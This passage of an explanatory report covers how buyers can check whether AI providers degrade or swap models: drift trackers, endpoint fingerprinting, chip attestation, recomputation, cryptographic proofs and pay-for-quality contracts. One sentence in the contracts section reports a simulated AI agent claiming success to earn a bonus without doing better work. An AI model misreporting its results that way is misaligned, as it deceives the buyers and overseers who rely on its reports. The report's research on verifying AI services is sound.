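The programmer behind LiveNerf, another tracker, chose questions more carefully. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes putting 2,336 questions to Opus 5.5 four times each. The model answered about 97% of them either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. LiveNerf keeps 78 questions that the model sometimes gets right and asks them every day. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, with no significant change. The standard error of each comparison was 1.8 points. It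 would have been about 2.5 with new questions of the same difficulty every day, so repeating the questions reduced the error almost as much as doubling their number would have.

LiveNerf can reliably detect only a change of about 6.6 points over ten days. In a trial that secretly replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5, accuracy fell by 3.8 points, give or take 6.3, so accuracy alone didn't reveal the swap. When reasoning effort was lowered from high to medium, accuracy fell by an uncertain 4.2 points, but the number of output tokens fell by 26%. At low effort it fell by 62%. A tracker that measures length as well as accuracy could spot a cut in reasoning much sooner, provided the provider reports token counts honestly. A review of 80 questions also found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Choosing questions that a model answers inconsistently risks selecting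 flawed ones like these.

Repeating the same tasks only partly makes up for having few of them. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a tracker that gives models seven programming tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each. Those 294 attempts a day average out much of the randomness, but a change that affects other kinds of programming could leave the results on all seven tasks the same. Code Canary, presented in Benenson's *Introducing* (2026), instead pools users' ratings of their own coding agents. Anthropic already collects such ratings but doesn't publish them. Pooled ratings cover every kind of real work, but people who suspect a decline may be more likely to take part, and their ratings may be influenced by recent rumours.

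### Why a good score may not reach the customer

A model service can change after launch, so a test score from launch may no longer describe it. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that stability differed substantially between hosts of the same model and within a single host over time. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when asked, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. These findings do not establish that quality fell.

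Repeating a test can introduce bias. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the firm reruns tests on a schedule and when a provider asks, and shows the latest result. A host has more reason to ask for a rerun after an unlucky score than after a lucky one, and when it asks for one, it knows that a test is coming.

Testers may use different settings from customers. Artificial Analysis uses the highest reasoning mode and the longest output that each endpoint allows. This is a fair way to compare hosts at their best, but it would miss a provider that quietly lowered the default reasoning effort, which most customers use.

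Raters can have financial conflicts of interest. Artificial Analysis (2025) reserves the full version of its quarterly industry report for paying subscribers, who may include companies that it rates. It also worked with Google DeepMind on a benchmark announced in November 2026. There is no sign that the collaboration softened its ratings, since Google's endpoint for gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score of the 15 hosts. Hosts also have an interest in the scores. Clarifai (2025) issued a press release about its speed and price in Artificial Analysis' rankings, and a company that advertises a ranking has a reason to give the next test's requests special treatment.

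Volkswagen's diesel cars are an extreme example of special treatment during testing. Their software recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured its cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

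An AI provider could recognise a tester more easily than a car's software can recognise an emissions test. The provider sees the account name, the payment details and the text of every question, and few ordinary customers send the same 250 exam questions ten times. Nobody has published proof that a provider serves known testers a better model, but public benchmarks of this kind can't rule it out.

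A company doesn't need to recognise the tester when it can choose which model to submit. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and it ranked second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and called it experimental, but hadn't released it. LMArena later added the version that anyone could download, which ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, and it changed its own rules. A customer who chose Maverick for its original ranking would have got a different model from the one people had voted for.

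### Making tests harder to recognise

The simplest protection is to buy access as an ordinary customer, through accounts that don't lead back to the tester, and to spread the requests over random hours and days. The random timing would also catch degradation at busy times, when providers are most tempted to degrade the model. This approach costs little, but a provider that keeps copies of popular benchmarks can still recognize their questions, whoever sends them.

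Private questions solve that problem for a while. Artificial Analysis (2026) has added more private test sets to its separate ranking of models, although its comparison of hosts still uses public sets for tool calls and academic questions. But the provider receives each private question the first time a tester asks it, and could store it. Testers therefore have to keep writing new questions, and lose some of the statistical advantage of repeating old ones. LiveNerf publishes its raw logs so that anyone can check its work, but this also makes its requests easy to recognise. Publishing questions only after retiring them would be a reasonable compromise.

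Replaying real traffic is the closest a test can come to normal use. With customers' permission, a tester could take their past requests, remove private details, and send them to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model. These requests would look ordinary to the provider and reflect what customers need. However, they rarely come with a correct answer, so someone has to judge the replies or settle for a check such as whether a program runs. OpenRouter checks tool calls in live traffic, so there are no test requests for a provider to recognize, but it checks only the format of the calls.

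A tester can also look for special treatment by sending the same questions from a known account and an anonymous one. If 12% of answers differ between the accounts, the tester would need about 1,050 questions to detect a three-point advantage for the known account. The questions should be new, because a provider that recognised them would treat both accounts equally well.

### Who would pay for monitoring

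Monitoring benefits buyers who pay nothing for it. Marginlab's operator estimated that running 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at the prices programmers pay, or roughly $37,000 to $55,000 a year, and uses a $200-a-month subscription instead. Suppose reliable results from a full-price tracker were worth $20 a year to each of 10,000 users. The results would be worth $200,000 in total, several times their cost, but no single user would pay for the tracker, and each would rather let someone else buy it. Charging for the results would exclude many of the people they could help. This probably helps explain why hobbyists run several of the trackers, with samples that are too small.

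Gateways have the best commercial reason to pay for monitoring, because they serve many buyers and can recover the cost by keeping them. Developers such as Moonshot also have a reason to pay. Monitoring funded by either group mainly covers open-weight models. When only the developer sells a closed model, a gateway has no other host to send customers to, and the developer shouldn't fund the monitoring because it has a conflict of interest.

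A large customer could fill part of that gap. A company that spends $10 million a year on one model could pay for a $50,000 tracker with half a percent of that spending, and would benefit even if everyone else used the results for free. But it would have little reason to publish the results, and might prefer to use them privately to negotiate a refund.

Other funding would have to come from people who don't expect to profit. A non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, commissioned the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Governments could also pay, as they have for public analysts who test food. Providers could contribute to a common fund, but an independent body would have to choose the testers and the timing, so that no provider could hire a lenient tester or ask for a retest after a bad result.

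## Technical proof of which model ran

Outside testers see only the returned text, and a provider can recognise many of their tests. To convince buyers, a provider can supply better evidence, but it must first commit to which model it will run. Usually it publishes a hash of the model, a short number calculated from the weights so that nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash.

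### Reports signed by the chip

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, known as a trusted execution environment. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint this way on an NVIDIA H100 chip, paired with a main processor that has the same feature. The buyer's assurance, or attestation, comes about in steps:

1. The main processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up files as it loads them. A program in those files then checks the disk, which holds the serving software.
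2. The sealed machine opens an encrypted channel to the H100, so the provider can't change data on the way.
3. The serving software hashes the weights and checks that the model's name always goes with the same hash.
4. The software creates an encryption key that never leaves the sealed area, and the processor signs a report of what it measured.
5. The buyer checks the signature, compares the hashes with the published ones, and uses the key to confirm that the connection ends inside the sealed machine.

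Anyone can calculate the right hash for an open-weight model. The serving software has to be open source, because a buyer can't use the hash of a secret program to find out what the program does.

With Llama-3 8B, the protection cut tokens per second by 15% for one request at a time, but by only 2.9% for 64 at once, which is closer to how providers work. The first token took 6 to 11 milliseconds longer to arrive. These 2025 figures are for a small model on one chip. The test didn't cover larger models, which run on several chips that constantly exchange data.

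Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker. Song points out that buyers depend on the maker's secret keys and firmware, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic, for example, serves some of its traffic on TPUs. Attestation also identifies software without showing that it works correctly. The compiler fault that damaged Anthropic's answers in 2025 would have passed attestation if the published hash was for the faulty version. If a gateway sits between buyer and host, the buyer's encrypted connection ends there, so the buyer has to trust the gateway too.

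### Repeating the computation

A verifier with the same weights can repeat some of the provider's computation, but an unexpected token may come from a different model or just from random sampling. *DiFR* presents Token-DiFR, which removes most of this randomness by having the provider and verifier agree beforehand on the weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed.

Popular serving software such as vLLM runs the sampling lottery by adding a random number to each token's raw score and choosing the highest total. For token *i*, with raw score *zᵢ*, temperature *T* and random number *gᵢ*, the total is *zᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*. The seed fixes the random numbers, so the verifier can calculate the totals too. Each returned token then gets the score

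gap = verifier's highest total − verifier's total for the returned token.

Suppose the verifier's totals for Feynman's birthplace are 2.30 for "Queens", 2.28 for "New" and 0.60 for "Boston". If the provider returned "Queens", the gap is zero. If it returned "New", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "Boston", the gap is 1.70, which rounding almost never produces.

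The researchers ran the agreed model on different NVIDIA chips to measure how large the gaps get when a provider is honest, and set the threshold from the results. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A verifier who accepts more kinds of hardware has to tolerate larger gaps, and therefore misses more changes. With Qwen3-30B on a mixture of chips, the basic score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, but it could when the verifier used the provider's own setup. One widely used program ran this model with gaps about as large as those an 8-bit cache causes, so someone has to decide whether to count gaps of that size as noise or degradation.

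Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) from 300 output tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Tests on text alone can barely detect 8-bit copies, so a shared seed helps a great deal. Checking also takes little compute, because the verifier processes the finished answer in one pass, typically three to five times faster than a model writes it, and needs to check only a random sample.

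Anyone can already check an open-weight host this way at temperature zero, because choosing each token then involves no random numbers. But a dishonest host could run the proper model only for those requests. Checking requests at higher temperatures requires the host to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it samples.

Some providers could avoid the threshold by making their servers' outputs exactly repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) compared 10,000 runs on two H100 machines and found no difference in any bit. Raw scores from the older A100 differed by about one part in ten million, so exact replay needs a verifier with the same type of chip. Repeatability can also slow the server, as Thinking Machines' speed test showed.

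A provider can also send samples of the model's internal numbers along with the text. In *DiFR*, a compressed sample of this kind revealed the use of 4-bit weights after two tokens. SVIP, a 2024 method by Sun and colleagues, instead trains a small model to recognise the internal numbers. Song reports that SVIP misses fewer than 5% of substitutions and wrongly flags fewer than 3% of answers from the promised model.

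Internal numbers don't show which model chose the words. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model, then run the real one over the finished text to get valid numbers. This seems to cost less than honest service, although *DiFR* argues that it costs as much. The paper estimates that reading costs a third to a fifth as much as writing, so if the cheap model costs a fifth as much as the real one, the trick would cost 40% to 53% of honest service. Token-DiFR would catch it, because the cheap model's tokens wouldn't match the real model's.

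All of these methods require the weights and the full input, which buyers of a closed model never have. Developers could still use the methods on their own servers. Token-DiFR would probably have detected the 2025 compiler fault, which did not show up in Anthropic's quality scores.

### Proving the whole computation

A cryptographic proof lets someone without the weights check the work. It relies on the fact that checking a result can be far easier than producing it. Suppose a provider says that multiplying the matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

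*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the test about 50 million. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near 2 billion, and *r* can take any of those values, a wrong *C* passes at most about once in 2 billion tries. Proof systems combine many such shortcuts with commitments, so the verifier doesn't need to see the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights except that they match the published hash and produced the answer.

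Generating the proof, which the provider does, is the expensive part. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one of the fastest systems, which proves 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. That is 40 to 64 times faster, per weight and token, than zkLLM, a leading system from 2024. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof costs about 6.4 cents, while the hypothetical host that charges $10 per million tokens would earn 4.1 cents from the same request. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

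Proofs need exact arithmetic, but ordinary serving rounds differently from one machine to the next. Solberg therefore requires the host to serve an integer version of the model, and gives the buyer very strong proof that this version ran. The integer version differs slightly from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two have the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. The integer versions of the Qwen3 models score within 1.7 points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics.

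Sable proves every generated token, including the random draws and the decision to stop, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the current version suits only open-weight models.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that hides the model's weights. One motive, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is that a routing service might secretly substitute a model to save money. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times normal running. According to Solberg, Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. By default a proof covers one token, while an optional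 mode covers a whole reply by a looser standard. Neither mode checks the random draws, and a proof still passes if the provider cuts the reply short.

### Proving a random sample

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, tries to lower the cost and avoid the integer version. The provider serves the model normally while recording intermediate results. After each answer it commits to the whole record, and a random challenge then picks the pieces it must prove. Each piece has to agree with the committed weights to within a tolerance calculated for that operation. If a share *b* of the computation is wrong, *k* random samples all miss it with probability

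(1 − *b*)*ᵏ*.

The table gives *b* for several cheats. The middle column counts only operations whose own output is wrong. The last column also counts operations that depend on a wrong output from up to three steps back.

| Cheat, tested on Qwen3-0.6B | Wrong, each operation alone | Wrong, with dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B served instead | 82.4% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 68.1% | 100% |
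| 8-bit weights | 68.1% | 100% |
| Every other layer skipped | 22.7% | 97.3% |
| The same, with zeros inserted to hide it | 0.01% | 98.7% |
| Only the last 16 tokens of context kept | 7.8% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of computing, not detection rates. At 68.1%, a single sample misses the cheating 31.9% of the time, and ten samples all miss it about once in 90,000 tries. The simpler count was misleading for the zeros because it is trivial to get the right answer when multiplying by zero. The paper also gives a figure of 38% for that cheat and doesn't reconcile it with the 98.7%.

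All the figures in the table come from tests of one model with 0.6 billion weights on six prompts, using simulated low-precision arithmetic. In a separate test on the same model, the verifier accepted the one honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest ones, including one with an altered system prompt. For larger models, most of the evidence concerns false alarms. Song found none in 1.85 million blocks of computation from five models, the largest with 30 billion weights. But on the largest model, the check detected only 11.5% of cases in which the provider sent a single token to the wrong expert.

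The number of samples needed depends mainly on how many times a cheating provider can retry. If the challenge comes from a hash of the provider's own record, the provider can add a new random number to get a new challenge, and repeat this until the samples miss the faulty work. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. When half the computation is wrong, 105 samples all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools: work on the input, work on the output, and the choice of tokens. If the buyer supplies the challenge after the provider has committed to its record, 51 samples per pool are enough to meet a less strict target.

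The guarantee doesn't cover answers in which less than half of a pool is wrong. If 10% is wrong, all 105 samples miss the errors about once in 64,000 attempts. According to Song, a provider's search for a favourable challenge took 12.5 milliseconds in an earlier sampling system by Lim and Yong, so that system needs challenges from outside. Buyers have good reason to insist on supplying the challenge here too.

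Even with sampling, the proofs are still slow to produce. In the newest version, one answer from the 0.6-billion-weight model took 5.5 seconds to generate and 570 seconds to prove, about 103 times as long. Honest providers could also fail the check by accident. On this model, a default setting in PyTorch, a standard software library, pushed some results outside the tolerance by a factor of up to 31 until Song turned it off.

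### Committing to a secret model

A developer can commit to weights without publishing them. In the basic scheme of *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the developer publishes a hash of the weights and sends a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. Song adds a one-time proof that the hash covers a complete and correctly formatted model, and mixes secret random numbers into the hash. Without the random numbers, an outsider could check a guess at a hidden system prompt by hashing it and looking for a match.

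The commitment also has to remain usable for many proofs. According to Solberg, each FlashProve commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs, after which the developer needs a new one. Song's design has no such limit because the committed data never appears in a proof.

A hash shows that the model has stayed the same, but not that it was good to begin with. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model with weights chosen so that most of the computation collapses. An evaluator could close this gap by testing the model through its public endpoint and demanding proofs that tie the test answers to the hash. A customer whose answers came with proofs for the same hash would then know that they came from the tested model. A provider that served testers a better model would have to publish two hashes.

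### What the commitment leaves out

These methods check only what the provider committed to, which may leave out the system prompt, the effort setting or later editing of the text. The table applies the methods to changes described earlier and assumes that the verifier in the middle column has the model's weights. The entries are judgements, since nobody used these methods at the time.

| Change | Signed chip report | Recomputation | Proof of the computation |
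|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model or 4-bit copy | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Anthropic's compiler fault | Missed | Caught | Caught if it covers the choice of token |
| Steering of Fable 5 | Caught unless the published software included it | Caught | Caught |
| New hidden system prompt | Caught if committed | Caught if agreed | Caught if committed |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | Missed | Missed | Missed |
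| Codex's smaller context limit | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two would go undetected because the surrounding program changed the request before the model ran, and the model then processed the changed request as instructed.

Song's commitment covers more than most, including hidden prompts and the instructions that set reasoning effort. Each request carries a fresh random number from the customer, so the provider can't replay an old answer. Changing a hidden prompt changes the published commitment, so customers would see that something had changed, though not what. The design doesn't cover separate safety classifiers, summaries that another model writes of the hidden reasoning, or a model's own tendency to think less.

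An ordinary digital signature takes much less computation than any of these proofs, and one from the developer would be very useful against a reseller. If OpenAI signed the model name, the effort setting, and hashes of the request and answer, a reseller's customer could check that the answer came from OpenAI and that nobody had added a long hidden prompt on the way. The reseller would have to pass the signature on, but customers could treat a missing one as a warning. Song dismisses signed receipts because the signer is the party under suspicion, which is right when the suspect is the developer.

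### Who offers proofs, and who doesn't

Most of the companies working on cryptographic proofs are specialists. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026 and said it had solved the problem of making zero-knowledge proofs practical. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes another system for proving whole answers, and most of the researchers behind it work at Lagrange Labs. MoonMath.ai releases Sable as open-source software. Anthropic is the furthest along of the large developers, but its FlashProve is a prototype.

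Proving a small random sample of answers would be enough to deter a large provider from substituting models. Proving every answer would take too much computing with existing proof systems, whose overhead Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call prohibitive in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The invented host that sells 100,000 million tokens a month would answer about 24 million requests of 4,096 tokens, and at 20% dilution a substitute would handle 4.9 million of them. If an outsider picked one request in a million at random and demanded a proof for each, they would pick about five substituted answers a month on average and have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If each proof took 103 times as much computing as an answer, the proofs would add about 0.01% to the host's computing. Recording every answer so that the host could prove it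 later would add more overhead. In Song's tests with a 4-billion-weight model, recording slowed serving by 1% to 13%.

Other obstacles are probably harder to remove. Cai and colleagues see provider adoption as the main barrier to attestation, which needs particular hardware and open-source serving software. A large provider may use several kinds of chip and regard its serving software as a trade secret. With attestation, it could also no longer change precision or hidden prompts unnoticed, and a bug that users now mistake for bad luck would cause a proof to fail. It would gain little in return as long as customers trust its name and don't ask for evidence.

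A small company that hosts open-weight models can't rely on a famous name to earn trust, but its models' weights, and often its serving software, are already public. A sampling seed that users can set would let customers check which model ran, at almost no cost to the company, and would distinguish it from cheaper rivals that refuse to offer one.

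## Contracts that pay for quality

Buyers of closed models can't recompute an answer to check which model produced it, and few providers offer proofs. But buyers may still be able to tell whether the answers are good, and can make payment depend on that. Economists usually address moral hazard this way, and several papers since 2024 analyze what such contracts would require for AI services.

### Paying by measured quality

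*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a buyer who wants a provider to use its best model. The buyer announces in advance how much it will pay for each quality score. The provider then picks whichever model earns it the most and generates the answer. An evaluator, such as a set of software tests or another AI model, scores the answer, and the buyer pays accordingly. Payments can't be negative, so the buyer can't fine the provider for bad work.

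Suppose model *i* costs *cᵢ* per answer and gets score *j* with probability *Fᵢⱼ*, and the buyer pays *tⱼ* for that score. The provider chooses the best model, *n*, only if

Σⱼ *Fₙⱼtⱼ* − *cₙ* ≥ Σⱼ *Fᵢⱼtⱼ* − *cᵢ* for every other model *i*.

This is the incentive constraint. A flat price per answer always violates it, because the payment is the same on both sides and cancels, so the provider profits most by serving the cheapest model.

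Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, give figures that show how much money is involved. On a set of programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at $27.03 per task, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% of the time at $8.05. These are the prices that customers pay, and a provider's own costs would be lower, which would shrink the payments below in proportion. If the buyer pays *w* for a success and nothing for a failure, the constraint is

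0.61*w* − 27.03 ≥ 0.50*w* − 8.05,

so *w* has to be at least 18.98/0.11, or about $173. The buyer then expects to pay $105 per task for work that costs $27. It could instead settle for Sonnet at $8, so it would be paying $97 more for 11 extra successes per 100 tasks. That is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth more than about $880. If the buyer could verify the model and pay what it costs, the figure would fall to $173.

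Sreenivas and Larson analyse a similar contract in which the provider gets a fixed share of an answer's value and secretly picks both the model and the token budget. For two small Llama models, the larger costing four times as much per token, their formula predicts that the provider will switch to the larger one once the provider's share reaches about 37%. A learning algorithm that worked by trial and error switched at 41%. For another pair, no share was high enough to make the provider switch, because the better model's extra accuracy wasn't worth its cost. The provider has no reason to pad its answers under this contract, since it pays for every token itself. The analysis assumes that checking answers is free.

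### Contracts as statistical tests

Saig and colleagues proved that the best contracts of this kind are hypothesis tests with money attached. Divide every payment by the largest one, and the results lie between 0 and 1. Each can be read as the chance that a test passes an answer with that score. If the good model passes with probability *g* and the cheap one with probability *h*, the incentive constraint says that the largest payment times (*g* − *h*) must cover the good model's extra cost. Therefore

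largest payment = extra cost / (*g* − *h*),

expected payment = extra cost / (1 − *h*/*g*).

A buyer who wants to limit the largest payment needs the test whose power *g* exceeds its false-alarm rate *h* by the most, while a buyer who wants to minimise the average payment needs the test with the smallest ratio *h*/*g*, which favours very strict tests.

For example, the buyer could group the programming tasks in fives and pay only if all five succeed. Opus completes all five 8.4% of the time and Sonnet 3.1%, so *h*/*g* falls from 0.82 to 0.37. The expected payment drops to about $30 per task, barely above what Opus costs. But the payment for a successful batch rises to about $1,780, and few companies would sign a contract under which a provider that always uses Opus gets nothing for eleven batches out of twelve.

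Buyers seldom know a provider's costs, so Saig and colleagues also designed contracts that need only an upper limit on them. In tests with three sizes of Meta's CodeLlama, using this limit instead of the actual costs raised payments by about 15%. The easier of two programming benchmarks required larger payments because the models' success rates on it were closer together. For conversation, with GPT-4 scoring answers from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for poor answers, a base rate for most, and a bonus for the best. The models in these experiments are several generations old, and their costs are rough estimates based on electricity prices.

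### When the provider watches the score or the buyer leaves

The five-in-a-row contract is designed for a provider that picks one model for the whole batch. A single failure rules out payment, so a provider that learns each result before starting the next task has an incentive to switch to the cheaper model after the first failure. Opus has a 39% chance of failing the first task, and on average it would handle only 2.3 of the five.

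The contract also assumes that the buyer stays. If the buyer leaves at the first failure, the payment is always zero, however large the promised sum. The provider loses an average of $69 by using Opus and $16 by using Sonnet.

Paying for each success has the opposite weakness. Some buyers leave after one problem is solved. The provider then gets one payment whichever model it uses, and reaching that success costs it an average of $44 with Opus and $16 with Sonnet. Velasevic and colleagues show that the provider prefers the cheaper model for such buyers whenever the ratio of the models' costs per attempt (here 3.36) exceeds the ratio of their success rates (1.22).

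"Anytime contracts" are designed to work whatever rule the buyer follows for leaving. The contract tracks a likelihood ratio, *M*, which is the probability of the results so far under the cheap model divided by their probability under the good one. If the cheap model succeeds on 50% of tasks and the good one on 61%, each success multiplies *M* by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. When the relationship ends, the buyer pays a fixed sum *B* if *M* is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. The provider therefore gets paid if at least 56% of the tasks succeeded.

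The proof that no contract can do this with a smaller maximum payment is short. Take any rule for leaving, and let *w* be what the contract pays for a given record of results. Switching to the cheap model lowers the provider's expected payment by the average of *w* × (1 − *M*) over the records that the good model produces. Since *w* can't exceed *B*, this loss is at most *B* times the average of (1 − *M*), counting only records where *M* is below 1. That average is the total variation distance between the two models' records, the most by which their chances of producing any set of records can differ. So *B* has to be at least

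extra cost of the good model / total variation distance

for every rule, and hence at least the largest value that any rule gives. Paying *B* exactly when *M* is at most 1 reaches this limit.

For a buyer who may leave at any point during five tasks, *B* is about $518 for the whole relationship. If both sides knew the relationship would last exactly five tasks, $475 would be enough, so protection against early exits costs only about $43 in this case.

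The contract costs more if it also protects the provider. The buyer can raise the cutoff for *M* from 1 to 1/α, which guarantees that a provider using the good model loses its payment with probability at most α. In experiments with the Opus and Sonnet figures over 25 to 200 tasks, the markup over a contract with a known end date grew with stronger protection and with longer relationships.

Velasevic and colleagues also offer a version for buyers who don't know how often the cheap model succeeds. The buyer in effect bets repeatedly that the provider will miss its promised success rate, and refuses payment if the winnings grow too large. With the ideal stake, this is the same test as before, and a slightly wrong stake makes little difference. But to work out how much to pay, the buyer still needs to know the success rates and costs of both models, which outsiders rarely do.

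The guarantee is also limited to one specified alternative to the good model. In the five-task example, a provider whose first three tasks succeed has already secured the payment and can safely use Sonnet for the other two. In one experiment, a contract written for Claude Sonnet 4.5 deterred the use of every other Claude model on a public leaderboard, but the experiment tested only alternatives that used a single model throughout. Buyers can also take advantage of the contract by leaving early. After one success and one failure, *M* is 1.05, so a buyer who leaves then owes nothing for the solved task, even though the provider has spent $54.

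### Saving on evaluation

Careful evaluation can cost more than the answer. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) propose contracts that let the buyer check a cheap signal first and pay for a closer inspection only when the signal makes it worthwhile. In their main experiment, the provider chooses among three OpenAI models. The buyer measures the length of each answer for free and can then pay to have it compared with one from a reference model. GPT-4o mini tends to write longer answers than the more expensive GPT-4o, so under the best contract the buyer inspects only the short ones. The buyer pays $0.47 for each short answer that beats the reference and $0.03 for each long one. The buyer does 14% better than under the best contract that doesn't let them choose when to inspect. However, the calculation doesn't account for a provider that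 tells the cheap model to be brief.

In a second experiment, on software repair, the cheapest design ran 3 tests on every provider's work and kept 17 more in reserve. Finding the best adaptive contract is computationally intractable in general, but fast methods exist if the provider has only a few models or the two evaluations are independent.

In theory, a buyer can save more by inspecting at random. If the buyer halves the chance of inspection and doubles the payment after one, the provider's incentives stay the same and the inspection bill halves. The buyer can repeat this indefinitely, so there is no best contract. In the programming example, a buyer who checked one task in a hundred would have to pay about $17,000 for each success it found. Saig and colleagues avoid this absurd result either by allowing inspection to reduce the payment but not increase it, or by assuming that the buyer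 can't commit to an inspection rate in advance.

### Obstacles in practice

All these contracts become more expensive as measurement gets worse. If the evaluator in the programming example misjudges a tenth of the results, the measured gap between the models shrinks from 11 points to 8.8, and the payment for a success rises from $173 to $216. The 11-point estimate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 50 tasks, too few to rule out a gap of 5 points or none at all. If the true gap were 5 points, the buyer would need to pay $380 for a success, and a provider offered $173 would use Sonnet.

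Providers may also improve the score without improving the work. In the simulation in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an AI agent that could earn a bonus just by claiming success claimed it but performed no better. Verifying every task raised the success rate from 54% to 63%, but the buyer spent more on checks and payments than it gained. A provider that knows the evaluator could also tune a small model to score well with it.

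*TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for standard financial contracts in AI services, points out that a contract can state a quality requirement without settling how to verify it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests an AI judge whose pass or fail verdict releases the payment automatically. The losing party would have good reason to challenge the verdict, particularly because the judge is itself an AI service that someone could degrade. The parties would need to agree on the judge's exact version, the sample of answers it judges, and who pays for a second opinion.

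Most buyers couldn't get such terms anyway. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the buyer has enough bargaining power to set the contract, or can join with others who do. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) expect that only large customers will be able to negotiate payment by results if a few companies come to dominate the market. If providers compete hard on performance, paying for computing may remain the norm. They also consider that payment by results may spread because customers like it, and note that Amazon's 2026 guidance for businesses recommends it. For instance, an AI recruiter would earn a fee for each suitable candidate and each hire.

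Some companies that sell finished AI products already charge for results. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that Intercom cut the price of its customer-service agent from $2 to $0.99 for each problem resolved, and later redefined the unit it charges for. At $0.99, a model that resolves 11 more problems per 100 conversations brings in only about 11 cents more per conversation, so the seller has no reason to use it if it adds more than that to the cost of each conversation. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* argues that a resolved problem is not always what the customer values. For example, a problem might count as resolved when a shopper gives up and closes the chat. Activant also cites a survey in which only 7% of enterprises preferred to pay by outcome. Dalmia (2026), in *A Commodity Indexed Pricing Framework for Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that pure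 outcome pricing leaves sellers with the whole risk of a task that takes far more computing than expected.

### What service agreements promise

Most customers have to rely on simpler terms. The most useful is probably a pinned version, such as one of Anthropic's fixed model IDs. Pinning defines what would count as a breach and lets a customer compare this month's answers with last month's, though it doesn't reward quality. A pinned version lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. On March 24, 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced it was retiring several numbered versions of its image generator and advised customers to move to a different model by June 30.

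Change notices depend on the provider's honesty. In an earlier version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to email business customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, says a customer who receives such an email may end the contract with 30 days' written notice. This clause doesn't help a customer who suspects an unannounced reduction. The terms also limit damages to twelve months' fees and exclude lost profits.

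Service-level agreements tie money to measured results such as uptime and speed, rather than to quality. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets a monthly uptime target and, for customers who reserve capacity, a speed target that responses must meet 99% of the time. If Google misses a target, customers can get credits, which are their "sole and exclusive remedy". Neither this agreement nor these OpenAI terms promise a level of accuracy, though other large providers' terms may differ, and big customers can negotiate private ones. A speed target with no quality target might even make quality worse, because a provider can easily meet it by using a smaller model or shortening the model's reasoning.

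Credits are also a weak incentive if customers don't collect them. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates with software suppliers, found that customers left 60% to 80% of eligible Google Cloud credits unclaimed. Customers have to file each claim within 30 or 60 days and support it with their own logs.

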